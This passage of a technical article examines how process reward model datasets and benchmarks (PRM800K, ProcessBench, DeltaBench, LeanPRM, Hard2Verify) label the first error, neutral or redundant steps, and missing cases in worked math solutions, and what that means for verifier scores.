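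The phase 2 instructions are more specific. All the steps in this table may be free of false statements.

| What the step does | Rating |
|---|---|
| Tries a sensible direction that later turns out to be wrong | Positive |
| Restates an earlier step, or offers encouragement | Neutral |
| Keeps making small advances when a decisive one is due | Neutral |
| Starts a repetition that should obviously stop | Negative |
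| Attempts something unreasonable for this problem | Negative |
| Leads into an immediately obvious dead end, or in circles | Negative |
| Makes a correct claim that takes pencil and paper to check | Negative |

Under the scheme's most lenient rule, in the first row, a step can earn the top rating if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it is "ultimately the wrong direction". OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from attempts that don't work out, and a model can't learn this from data that penalizes every such attempt. A rollout label could well be 0 at the same step, if none of the completer's attempts from there reach the correct answer.

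The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that labels of this kind need to show only whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. This describes the positive rating well but the negative rating less well, because labellers could also reject a correct step for being unreasonable, repetitive or hard to check. PRM800K's first-error label therefore marks the first unacceptable step, which is often but not always the first incorrect one.

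First-error labels catch hopeless approaches mainly where they are easy to recognise, and this varies with the problem. If a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3 and begins by adding up the multiples of 2, a labeller could fairly call that unreasonable and mark an error. On a hard problem, an equally useless step might pass. For example, Lightman and colleagues print a problem that asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, because it is hard to see which trigonometric identities will help. A smart person would also try true identities that turn out not to help, so such a step deserves a positive rating under the instructions.

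The instructions illustrate stalling with the problem of finding the last digit of 2^10000. A model might work out that 2^1 ends in 2, 2^2 in 4, 2^3 in 8 and 2^4 in 6. The last digits then repeat in the same order. These first lines are rated positive because they help to reveal the pattern. If the model keeps calculating powers without noticing the pattern, the labeller should switch from positive to neutral, and anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10 is a reasonable place to do so. Every line is a correct calculation of the same kind, so the change of rating depends on what the model has already written.

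Neither rating counts as an error, so the switch doesn't affect the first-error label. But the instructions also count it as an error to lead the solution into repetition that should obviously stop. A labeller who reads a fortieth power of 2 could apply that rule and mark a correct calculation as the first error. The instructions give no number for this second limit, and OpenAI told labellers they didn't need to be completely systematic about grey areas.

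### The rule for incomplete answers

A missing case is harder to label, because every step may be correct and reasonable. OpenAI's rule was to check for completeness at the final step, where the model writes "Answer:". If the labeller has found no mistake by then but the solution is incomplete, they mark the answer bad. Hard2Verify, a later benchmark, has a similar rule.

The instructions work through the equation x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1. The model's solution has three steps:

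0. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0. (Good.)
1. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. (Good, or perhaps okay.)
2. Answer: x = −1. (Bad.)

Step 1 is true because it states its condition. Labellers may rate it neutral because it leaves unclear what happens when x is 0, but they can't call it an error, since the model could still handle that case in the next line. The model never does, so the solution is incomplete and the answer is bad.

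This result doesn't require a special rule. "The answer is x = −1" is false if the problem asks for all solutions, so the soundness argument implies an error somewhere, provided the answer counts as a step. The labeller can also see from the answer key that a solution is missing.

In the proof version, the model has to show that the solutions are integers. The first two steps are the same. The model then writes that −1 is an integer, followed by "QED". The conclusion is true because 0 is also an integer, so an answer key would not reveal the gap. The closing step is still bad because the model never considered the case x = 0. If the model adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is also an integer, every step is good. The complete and incomplete proofs are identical until the last step, so they could not have been distinguished by labels on earlier steps.

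The rule reasonably treats "QED" as a claim that the proof is complete, so a first-error label can record an omission even when every statement about the mathematics is true. Labellers also have a step to mark as wrong when a proof verifies a few examples and stops, as long as the output includes a statement that the proof is finished.

The label on the final answer also catches other flaws in the solution as a whole. The instructions require a final answer to be correct and to follow clearly from the reasoning before it. A solution that answers a different question, gives a bound instead of a value, or abandons its argument and guesses will get a negative label at the answer, if it hasn't had one earlier. In the released data, a labelling session can end because the labeller found an error, reached a correct answer, reported a faulty problem or gave up. There is no code for a wrong solution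 without an error, and none is needed, because a wrong final answer counts as an error under these rules.

The label doesn't record the kind of failure. If the model had considered both cases correctly and then miscopied the result as "Answer: x = 1", the first error would still be at step 2, so a forgotten case and a copying mistake get the same label. The label also doesn't identify step 1, where the model set the case x = 0 aside.

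A PRM has to learn two tasks from such labels. At most steps, it judges whether the new line is acceptable given the lines before it. At the answer, it must also judge whether the solution is missing anything. It can do this in principle, since its input by then includes the full solution. But PRM800K provides little training in detecting gaps in proofs whose conclusions are true, which is harder, because Lightman and colleagues took their problems from MATH, where a program can check the final answers. A PRM trained on these data could learn to recognise wrong answers without learning to detect such gaps.

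### First mistakes and convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues defend stopping at the first error partly on grounds of labelling effort. Without an answer key, they write, "determining the correctness of a solution is equivalent to identifying its first mistake". A grader must look for a mistake anyway, so recording its position takes little extra work.

The completeness rule makes this equivalence hold for incomplete solutions. If a proof covers one case and then claims to be finished, the labeller must mark its last step, which becomes its first mistake. If the label recorded only false statements, such a proof could be wrong without having a first mistake. A labeller can stop reading at a false calculation, but has to read to the end and think about what a full solution needs before marking an omission.

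Choosing convincing wrong answers for phase 2 relies on the same equivalence, since it assumes that the PRM has misjudged a step in each. The answer rule nearly guarantees this, because even if the labeller accepts every earlier step, the wrong answer itself is negative and the PRM has rated it too highly. The exception is when the automatic grader makes a mistake, which Lightman and colleagues acknowledge happens.

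But how much the PRM learns from such a solution depends on where the error is. If the labeller finds a bad step halfway through, the PRM learns something it couldn't have learned from an outcome label. If only the answer is bad, the label just adds that the earlier steps were acceptable, which is useful but doesn't show why the solution failed.

An omission can turn into an ordinary error, as it does in one wrong solution that the finished PRM failed to catch. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counts 30 possible outcomes and then states that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, because there are five colours. But Bob now has two balls of the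 colour he received and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6. The omission produces a false number in the middle of the solution, so the first error has a clear position.

In their smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues used a large PRM in place of human labellers. They counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and a solution as correct if and only if it had no incorrect step. Outcome labels made this way trained better reward models than labels from checking final answers. The researchers attribute the difference to final-answer checks accepting solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They also estimated that choosing mostly convincing wrong answers made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Both results rely on the large PRM's judgements, so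 neither tests whether that PRM detects missing cases.

### From step ratings to a score

Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, counting neutral steps as acceptable. They also tried using the lowest step probability instead of the product, and counting neutral steps as bad.

The equation x² + x = 0 can illustrate the difference. Suppose a PRM gives step 0 a 0.95 probability of being positive and a 0.04 probability of being neutral. For step 1, which sets aside the case x = 0, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.36. They are 0.08 and 0.02 for the answer "x = −1", and 0.90 and 0.06 for a complete final step that adds the case x = 0 and gives both solutions. If neutral counts as good, the incomplete solution scores 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.10, or about 0.10. The table gives these invented scores for all four methods, along with the accuracy that Lightman and colleagues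 measured.

| Scoring method | Incomplete solution | Complete solution | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, neutral counts as good | 0.10 | 0.91 | 78.2% |
| Minimum, neutral counts as good | 0.10 | 0.96 | 77.6% |
| Product, neutral counts as bad | 0.05 | 0.51 | 77.4% |
| Minimum, neutral counts as bad | 0.08 | 0.60 | 77.8% |

Every method scores the complete solution higher, although its score under the product method falls by almost half when neutral labels count as bad. Both solutions contain the doubtful step 1, so penalising it doesn't change their ranking.

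Each step of a detour also lowers the product slightly, even when neutral steps count as good. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. A solution with ten harmless extra lines can therefore rank below a shorter one, although the PRM gives every step in both a high probability of being correct.

The accuracies come from a best-of-N test, in which the PRM picks one of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answer. They range from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. Counting a valid step without progress as good or bad made little difference to how often the PRM picked a solution with the right answer.

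This is weaker evidence about stalling than it may seem. The sample left out every solution that reached no answer within 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so the test excluded the most severe stalls. With so many candidates, the PRM can also usually choose a direct solution over a rambling one, however it counts neutral steps, so the test shows little about how to judge a single solution.

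The choice did matter in a test of whether a model can find errors. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models called ReasonEval on PRM800K's three ratings. They defined a step's validity as its probability of being positive or neutral, and its redundancy as its probability of being neutral. They tested the models on 159 solutions that reached the right answer, 83 of which contained an incorrect step.

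They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good step scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Counting neutral steps as valid improved the AUC for individual steps with all seven base models, from 67.1% to 80.0% with the weakest and from 89.6% to 92.8% with the strongest. A step that makes no progress is usually still correct, so treating it as a mistake causes false alarms.

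ReasonEval was much worse at finding redundant steps, with an AUC between 67% and 73%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of redundancy, which fits the freedom OpenAI gave its labellers. They also found that solutions with wrong answers had higher redundancy scores, and suggest that a model that can't solve a problem makes more attempts without real progress. If so, neutral labels carry some information about dead ends. But this is only a tendency, because some of the models they tested got high redundancy scores just for routinely restating the problem first.

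### Training without the neutral label

Much later work has dropped the middle rating. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) labels each step 1 until the first error, which it labels 0. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the standard training label for a solution is the position of its first wrong step. The annotation tool Potato has an optional neutral button for rating steps independently but disables it when annotators mark only the first error, according to its documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. With such labels, a solution that lists forty powers of 2 is rated no worse than one that spots the pattern after four, unless someone counts the repetition as an error.

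In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) tested how verifiers treat such steps. They took solutions to GSM8K problems and inserted steps that were true but added nothing: exact copies, paraphrases, one step split into many, circular arguments, and irrelevant facts. GPT-4o wrote all but the exact copies. Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each type it wrote and found that 29 of the irrelevant facts and all 30 circular arguments were as intended.

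They then measured how many of these steps each verifier would keep. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM kept 97.5% of the irrelevant steps, slightly more than the 95.1% it kept of the original steps in the same solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version kept 89.6%. Lee and Yu call this a blind spot. A model trained to judge correctness should keep these steps, because they are correct, but this means that a high score from such a PRM doesn't show that a solution is progressing toward an answer.

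ReasonEval, which was trained on the neutral label, did much better on two kinds of useless step. Its largest version kept only 3.3% of the irrelevant steps and 37.6% of the circular ones. It still kept 77.8% of the exact copies, which ought to be the easiest to recognise. Lee and Yu propose their own measure, which removes every copy but leaves only about half of the original human-written steps untouched. It marks most of the others for merging with a neighbouring step. The measure is designed to shorten solutions and can't show whether a solution's approach was going to fail.

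### Separating usefulness from correctness

Annotators can also label progress and correctness separately. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions come from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which try an idea, check it and often start again. Annotators labelled each solution in full, because stopping at the first error would have left much of it unlabelled.

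Annotators labelled sections instead of single steps. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, each dealing with one subtask. For every section, annotators recorded whether it starts a new strategy, is useful, contains an error, and correctly reconsiders earlier work. If they found an error, they also noted the first step where it occurs and gave an explanation and a correction. A section counts as useful if it can help lead to the right answer. Annotators can therefore mark a section as correct but useless, which a first-error label doesn't allow.

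On average, 27% of the reasoning in DeltaBench was not useful. DeltaBench calls this share redundant, but it may include intelligent attempts that failed. Such an attempt could earn PRM800K's top rating, because OpenAI asked whether a smart person might try it. DeltaBench considers how the attempt contributed to the right answer, which is closer to what rollouts measure. A low usefulness rate can therefore mean that a model wastes words or that the problem required some exploration.

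DeltaBench also has error categories for several whole-solution flaws, including "strategy error" for an unsuitable approach, "boundary omission" for neglected edge cases, and "problem misunderstanding" for a wrong reading of the task. The forgotten case x = 0 would fit "boundary omission". Annotators still have to attach each error to a section and a step, so they must decide where to put an omission, but a reader can at least see what was missing.

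He and colleagues asked language models to find all the faulty sections. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 score of 40.8% (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right). Among the five most common error types, models generally did worst on strategy errors (23% for DeepSeek-V3, for example) and best on calculation errors (36% for the same model). The scores are out of date, since these models are nearly two years old and current ones are far stronger. The gap between the two error types is what one would expect if a checker can verify a calculation from a single line but needs to understand the whole problem to see that an approach is unsuitable.

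## ProcessBench: completeness errors and the solutions that were thrown out

ProcessBench tests how well a model can check a worked solution to a problem. The model must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if no step is wrong. Alibaba's Qwen team published the benchmark in December 2024, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in October 2026. Its definition of an error lets annotators mark a step as wrong for some omissions. But the team removed every solution that had a wrong answer and no step that its experts considered wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well a checker handles a solution whose steps are all sound but whose answer is wrong.

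### How the Qwen team collected the labels

ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two largely at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues had another model compare the final answers with the reference answers, then balanced the set to include 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for every other source.

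The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. Three of them labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, and accepted a label once three people had given it.

Annotators only had to find mistakes, not solve the problems. But they reported becoming "quite hesitant" when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, and both their speed and label quality suffered. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions but told them to check the model's solution step by step.

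Annotators wouldn't strictly need to know a route to the answer if a label recorded only whether a line is true and follows from earlier lines. But olympiad solutions skip a lot of work, and it is hard to judge whether a gap is harmless without knowing what the rest of the argument needs. The reference solution helps annotators judge these gaps, but it may bias them towards one route.

### Completeness errors

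The guidelines list four kinds of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or formulas. Logical errors are invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem, which would include misreading the question. Completeness errors are "missing crucial conditions, constraints, or necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity".

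A dead end fits none of these descriptions because its steps are true and justified, but useless. Annotators should normally accept such steps and mark whatever false claim the model makes later. However, the list isn't exhaustive, and Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise. An annotator could therefore still reject a hopeless step, but ProcessBench has no written rule for doing so, as PRM800K does.

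The definition of a completeness error doesn't specify which step contains the error. In the incomplete solution of x² + x = 0, OpenAI's instructions put the error at step 2, the answer x = −1. A ProcessBench annotator could also choose step 2, because the answer lacks a solution, or step 1, because the model drops the case x = 0 there. Both choices are defensible, but the benchmark accepts only one, so a checker that finds the flaw but gives the other step number gets no credit. AdvancedMathBench, a later benchmark for proofs, does not use first-error labels.

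A missing justification also has to "affect the solution's validity" to count as an error. If a model uses the fact that n(n + 1) is even without proving it, the omission doesn't make the solution invalid, so the step should pass. Annotators had to judge for themselves which omissions affect validity, and they could reasonably disagree.

Zheng and colleagues didn't ask annotators to record the type of each error, because they considered sorting errors into categories intractable. So nobody can count the completeness errors in ProcessBench or look up where annotators tended to mark them.

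### Solutions on which the experts disagreed

The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, nearly all because no label got three votes. If five experts split between only two labels, one label must get at least three votes, so the three-vote rule discards a solution only if the experts gave at least three different labels.

Experts can easily give an omission three different labels, which should rarely happen with an ordinary miscalculation. In the equation above, one expert might choose step 1, another step 2, and a third −1 if they didn't notice the missing case or thought it minor. If each of five experts picked one of three labels at random, no label would get three votes in 90 of the 243 equally likely combinations, or 37%. Real experts don't choose at random, but the calculation suggests that the rule discards solutions more often when the flaw has no clear position.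 Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may have come from particularly hard problems, but they don't break them down by type of flaw, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Experts also disagreed on many of the remaining labels. Among solutions labelled as flawed, the first three experts all agreed on the position of the error in 66.7% for GSM8K and 47.8% for Omni-MATH. For solutions labelled as correct, the figures were 95.9% and 80.1%. Of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed a fifth expert to settle the label, so two of the five experts disagreed with the final label in each case. These labels count as much in scoring as the unanimous ones.

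### Wrong answers without a wrong step

Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that had a wrong answer but no wrong step. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad-level sets.

After filtering, the paper's statistics list 207 GSM8K solutions labelled as flawed and 193 labelled as correct. All 193 have right answers, because the filter removed any correct-looking solution with a wrong answer. The set has 200 solutions with right answers, so the other 7 must be among the 207 labelled as flawed. The remaining 200 flawed solutions have wrong answers. The same subtraction works for the other sets.

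| Solutions in ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no wrong step | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 | 1,179 |
| Right answer, wrong step | 7 | 94 | 161 | 259 | 521 |
| Wrong answer, wrong step | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,700 |
| Wrong answer, no wrong step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row come from the filter, so they aren't evidence about how models fail. All 1,700 solutions with a wrong answer have an error at a numbered step because the team removed those without one.

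The discarded cases have several possible explanations. The experts may have missed a mistake. The reference answer may have been wrong, or the model that compared the answers may have marked two forms of the same number as different. Or the solution may have had a flaw as a whole, such as giving a correct bound where the problem asked for an exact value. All of these would be more common on hard problems, so the concentration of discarded cases in the olympiad-level sets doesn't help to distinguish them. The paper doesn't report any follow-up to determine which explanation applied.

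Still, one can estimate how many there were. If 3,400 solutions remained after the team discarded 30%, the experts annotated about 4,900, and 1% of that is 49. Even if all 49 had real whole-solution flaws, they would be less than 3% of the solutions with wrong answers. This is roughly what one would expect from the soundness argument, because the final answer is part of the last step and an annotator can mark it as false. The estimate leaves out any such flaws in solutions the experts disagreed on.

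Annotators also seem to have found most errors well before the answer. Flawed solutions average between five and nine steps, and a large proportion of the labels fall on steps 0 to 3 in GSM8K and MATH and on steps 1 to 5 in the olympiad-level sets. If annotators had often accepted the whole argument and marked only the answer as wrong, more labels would fall on last steps.

It makes sense to leave unexplained cases out of a test of whether a model can locate errors, but a checker can exploit their absence. It can solve the problem itself, and if its answer matches the reference but differs from the solution's, some step must be labelled as wrong. A checker that assumed an error exactly when the final answer was wrong would correctly decide whether a solution contains an error in 2,879 of the 3,400 cases, or 85%. It would still have to find the step, so this shortcut alone doesn't earn a high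 score.

Later benchmarks have adopted the same filter. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 labelled solutions to science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*. When annotators disagreed, they saw each other's labels and reasons and had two rounds to reconsider. This addresses part of the disagreement problem, and the overall discard rate was about 15%. But LSR-Ben also excludes every solution with a wrong answer in which annotators found no wrong step, so it can't test how labels treat valid steps in a failed approach either.

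### Right answers with a wrong step

The opposite mismatch is common. Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 contain a wrong step. The share rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found the same trend for all the models that wrote solutions. They see this as a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. The rates come from open models from 2024 and may not hold for current systems.

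Completeness errors may explain part of the increase. Olympiad problems often ask for a largest or smallest value, which a model can guess from a few examples without showing that no better value exists. If the guess is correct, the answer is right but half of the argument is missing. This is less likely to happen in grade-school word problems. The labels don't include error types, so we can't tell how many of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers are incomplete in this way and how many contain a slip that didn't affect the answer.

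Zhang and colleagues tested open PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. All except the two they had released themselves detected fewer than half of the errors. They also trained three PRMs to compare sources of labels, and the one trained on rollout labels did worst on these solutions, as expected, since those labels depend on reaching the right answer.

### How the score works

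The ProcessBench score, called F1, combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions for which the checker gives exactly the right step number (a). The other is the share of correct solutions for which it answers −1 (b). The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On GSM8K, the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted 100% of the correct solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors. The ordinary average would be about 58, but F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5, or 26.8. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It located 40.6% of the errors but accepted only 4.7% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 8.4. A checker that always answers −1 scores 0. (DeltaBench's F1 is a different measure.)

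The overall score is the average over the four problem sets, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench gives a checker credit only if it picks the same step the experts marked as the error. For a dead end, that is usually the step where the model first wrote something false. Suppose a model takes a hopeless approach at step 1 and writes its first false statement at step 5, which the experts mark as the error. A checker that answers 1 has arguably given the more useful diagnosis, but it fails the item just like a checker that answers −1 (no error).

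### Scores in 2026

The best scores in the original paper were 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, 71.5 for the open model QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o. These scores are now out of date. Sun and colleagues tested newer models on ProcessBench for comparison with their own benchmark. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did the same in *LeanPRM* and also trained small verifiers. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ProcessBench to test a new type of PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

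| Model | ProcessBench F1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, with thinking | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, with thinking | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
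| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Reasoning State Propagation, 4 billion parameters | 65.8 | Gan and colleagues |

None of these scores reaches o1-mini's 87.9, although the newer models are far better at mathematics. Prompts and settings differed between the studies, so small differences mean little. Disagreement with the labels is a more plausible reason than limited mathematical ability for frontier models still scoring around 85. They may disagree because a label is wrong or because a flaw could belong to more than one step. The experts often disagreed with each other too, so such disagreements probably limit how high a model can score, though nobody has measured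 that limit.

On LSR-Ben, GPT-5.5 without thinking marked a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and passed over the labelled error in 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models tend to find too many errors and PRMs too few. An early mark may be a false alarm, or it may point to a gap that the annotators were willing to overlook, and the figures don't distinguish the two.

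ProcessBench scores are also a poor guide to how well a checker judges full proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the same models on IMO-GradingBench, where the task was to decide whether human-graded proofs of olympiad problems were fully correct. Claude Fable 5.1 and the small verifier trained on PRM800K are less than two points apart on ProcessBench. On the olympiad proofs, Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 85.4% and the small verifier had 57.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The small verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although graders had passed only 30%. These proofs are longer and harder than the solutions in ProcessBench, so missing arguments may not be the only reason for the wider gap.

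### Combining step labels with outcome labels

Reasoning State Propagation, the method that Gan and colleagues tested, keeps a running probability that the solution so far contains no unresolved error. At each step, the PRM estimates the chance that the step breaks a valid argument (α) and the chance that it repairs an invalid one (β). If p is the probability of a valid state before the step, the probability afterwards is

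p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With p = 0.9, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.37. On ProcessBench, the method outputs the first step where the probability falls below 0.5.

Training uses a fifth of PRM800K for the intermediate states and a larger set of outcome labels for the final state. The model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for an ordinary PRM trained in the same set-up with only step labels. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 70.5 with much more step-level training data. A model trained to predict the final outcome at every step scored only 37.6, although it was quite good at guiding a search for right answers.

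Switching off the repair probability lowered the ProcessBench score by 1.3 points and guided-search accuracy by 3.3 points. The smaller effect on ProcessBench is unsurprising, because a first-error label does not record anything after the error, including a successful correction.

Outcome labels can be a problem for this method when every step of a solution is valid but the solution answers a different question. Training on a "wrong" label pushes the final probability of a valid state towards 0, so the model can fit the label only by treating some valid step as a break. Gan and colleagues used outcome data that had already been filtered to reduce conflicts between answers and reasoning, and they consider the labels reliable in most cases. ProcessBench can't be used to test this directly because it contains no solutions of this type.

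### LeanPRM and steps that are true but unjustified

LeanPRM is a set of 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made without human annotators. A Claude model wrote each proof as numbered sentences and paired every sentence with a line for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean then checked the lines in order. Every step before the first failure is labeled "correct", and the failed step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". Another model call sorted out failures caused only by the formal syntax.

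This convention is stricter than ProcessBench's. Lean accepts a step only if the formal line establishes it, so a true claim without adequate support fails. The most common error class is an unjustified assumption, and another is a missing case or side condition. If a proof stops too soon, the last step counts as incorrect. In one example, the model has to show that two different numbers make a sum of quadratics zero. It derives an inequality, writes "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i" at step 19, and stops. This definition can't be false, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the proof ends there. All four commercial models in the study accepted all nineteen steps.

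The researchers trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K. The LeanPRM verifier did better on four of five benchmarks, including the olympiad proofs, where its balanced accuracy was 66.4%. But on ProcessBench it scored 74.9, 8.1 points below the PRM800K verifier and barely above the untrained model's 74.3.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of this gap comes from the different conventions, but say they "have not tested this directly". ProcessBench annotators should pass a step that is true but unjustified if the missing justification does no harm, while a verifier trained on LeanPRM should mark it as the first error. During a longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the verifier placed the first error too early rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379, or about 17% of the flawed solutions. This fits their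 explanation, but the training data changed between the first two measurements.

The gap might also come from the training data. PRM800K and part of ProcessBench use problems from MATH, so the PRM800K verifier had seen more solutions of the kind it was tested on. Errors in the LeanPRM labels could also teach a verifier to mark steps too early. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each to be correct and justified. The researchers explain that most of these were sound steps whose Lean line had failed for formal reasons. A verifier trained on such labels might reject sound steps on ProcessBench, which would raise the count of early marks just as a stricter standard of proof would. The researchers suggest auditing the early marks to see how many point to a real gap in the argument.

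## Hard2Verify: where annotators mark something that is missing

ProcessBench lets annotators count a missing condition or justification as an error but doesn't specify which step should get the label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) specifies that when a case is missing, annotators mark the step that states the result whose proof is incomplete. If the whole proof lacks a case, they mark the last step.

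### Hard problems with a label on every step

Pandit and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem and divided it into steps. The team removed unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which have no short final answer to compare with a reference. By the team's count, the share in ProcessBench is 10.3%.

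Hard2Verify employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. Annotators had the official solutions, but their instructions described these as examples of a valid approach, not the only one.

The annotators labelled every step, including those after an error. They marked a step as incorrect if it depended on an incorrect step, even if its own logic was fine. A later step that didn't use the error could still be correct. In total, they marked 780 steps as incorrect.

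A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions passed. The other 158 average 4.9 incorrect steps each, though many of those steps are wrong only because they build on an earlier mistake.

### The rule for missing cases

Hard2Verify requires each step to follow from the problem and earlier correct steps. It counts a missing case as a logical error, even though the missing text leaves "no concrete step to mark as incorrect". If the whole proof misses a case, annotators mark its conclusion and explain why. If the proof of an intermediate result misses a case, they mark the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it.

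The instructions give a toy example. A model has to prove a claim for all real numbers and treats positive and negative numbers separately, but its argument for positive numbers covers only integers. Written out as steps, the proof might look like this:

0. We treat positive and negative numbers separately.
1. The claim holds for every positive integer. (A valid proof follows.)
2. So it holds for every positive number.
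3. It holds for every negative number. (A valid proof follows.)
4. So it holds for every real number.

Step 2 is incorrect because it goes beyond what step 1 proved, and step 4 is incorrect because it depends on step 2. Steps 1 and 3 are fine.

This proof has a second gap, which the instructions don't mention. It omits zero, which is neither positive nor negative. The table shows how the rule applies to several versions of the proof.

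| Version of the proof | Incorrect steps | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only positive integers; omits zero | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Covers only positive integers; step 3 also proves the claim for zero | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Covers all positive numbers; omits zero | 4 | 4 |
| Same, but step 0 adds that every real number is positive or negative | 0 and 4 | 0 |
| Covers every case | None | −1 |

The first two versions get identical labels, although one has two gaps and the other has one. The third and fourth contain the same mistake, but the error moves from the end of the proof in the third to the beginning in the fourth because the fourth states the false assumption explicitly.

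### Where the rule puts the blame

Like PRM800K's rule for final answers, this rule keeps the verdict on the whole proof right. Hard2Verify extends the idea to intermediate results.

When the zero case is missing, step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so an annotator could mark it without a special rule. The rule matters most when the last line doesn't claim to finish the proof. If the model stops after step 3, annotators who follow the rule strictly must mark a true and fully proved statement about negative numbers as incorrect, just because it comes last. LeanPRM labels unfinished proofs the same way.

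The drawback is that the label marks where the proof's author claims to have closed the gap, rather than where the missing work belonged. To repair the version that omits only zero, the author would add a case after step 3 or change the plan in step 0, but both of those steps are labeled "correct". Annotators also had to write down what was missing, but a verifier's score depends only on the step labels.

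The rule also affects how much an omission counts. A case missing from the whole proof makes one step incorrect, while the same kind of gap in an early lemma can make most of the proof incorrect. A verifier scored on all 1,860 steps therefore loses little by overlooking a case missing from the whole proof.

### Matching the label exactly

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on three tasks: labelling every step, judging the whole solution, and finding the first error. On the last task, as in ProcessBench, a verifier gets credit only if it picks the labelled step.

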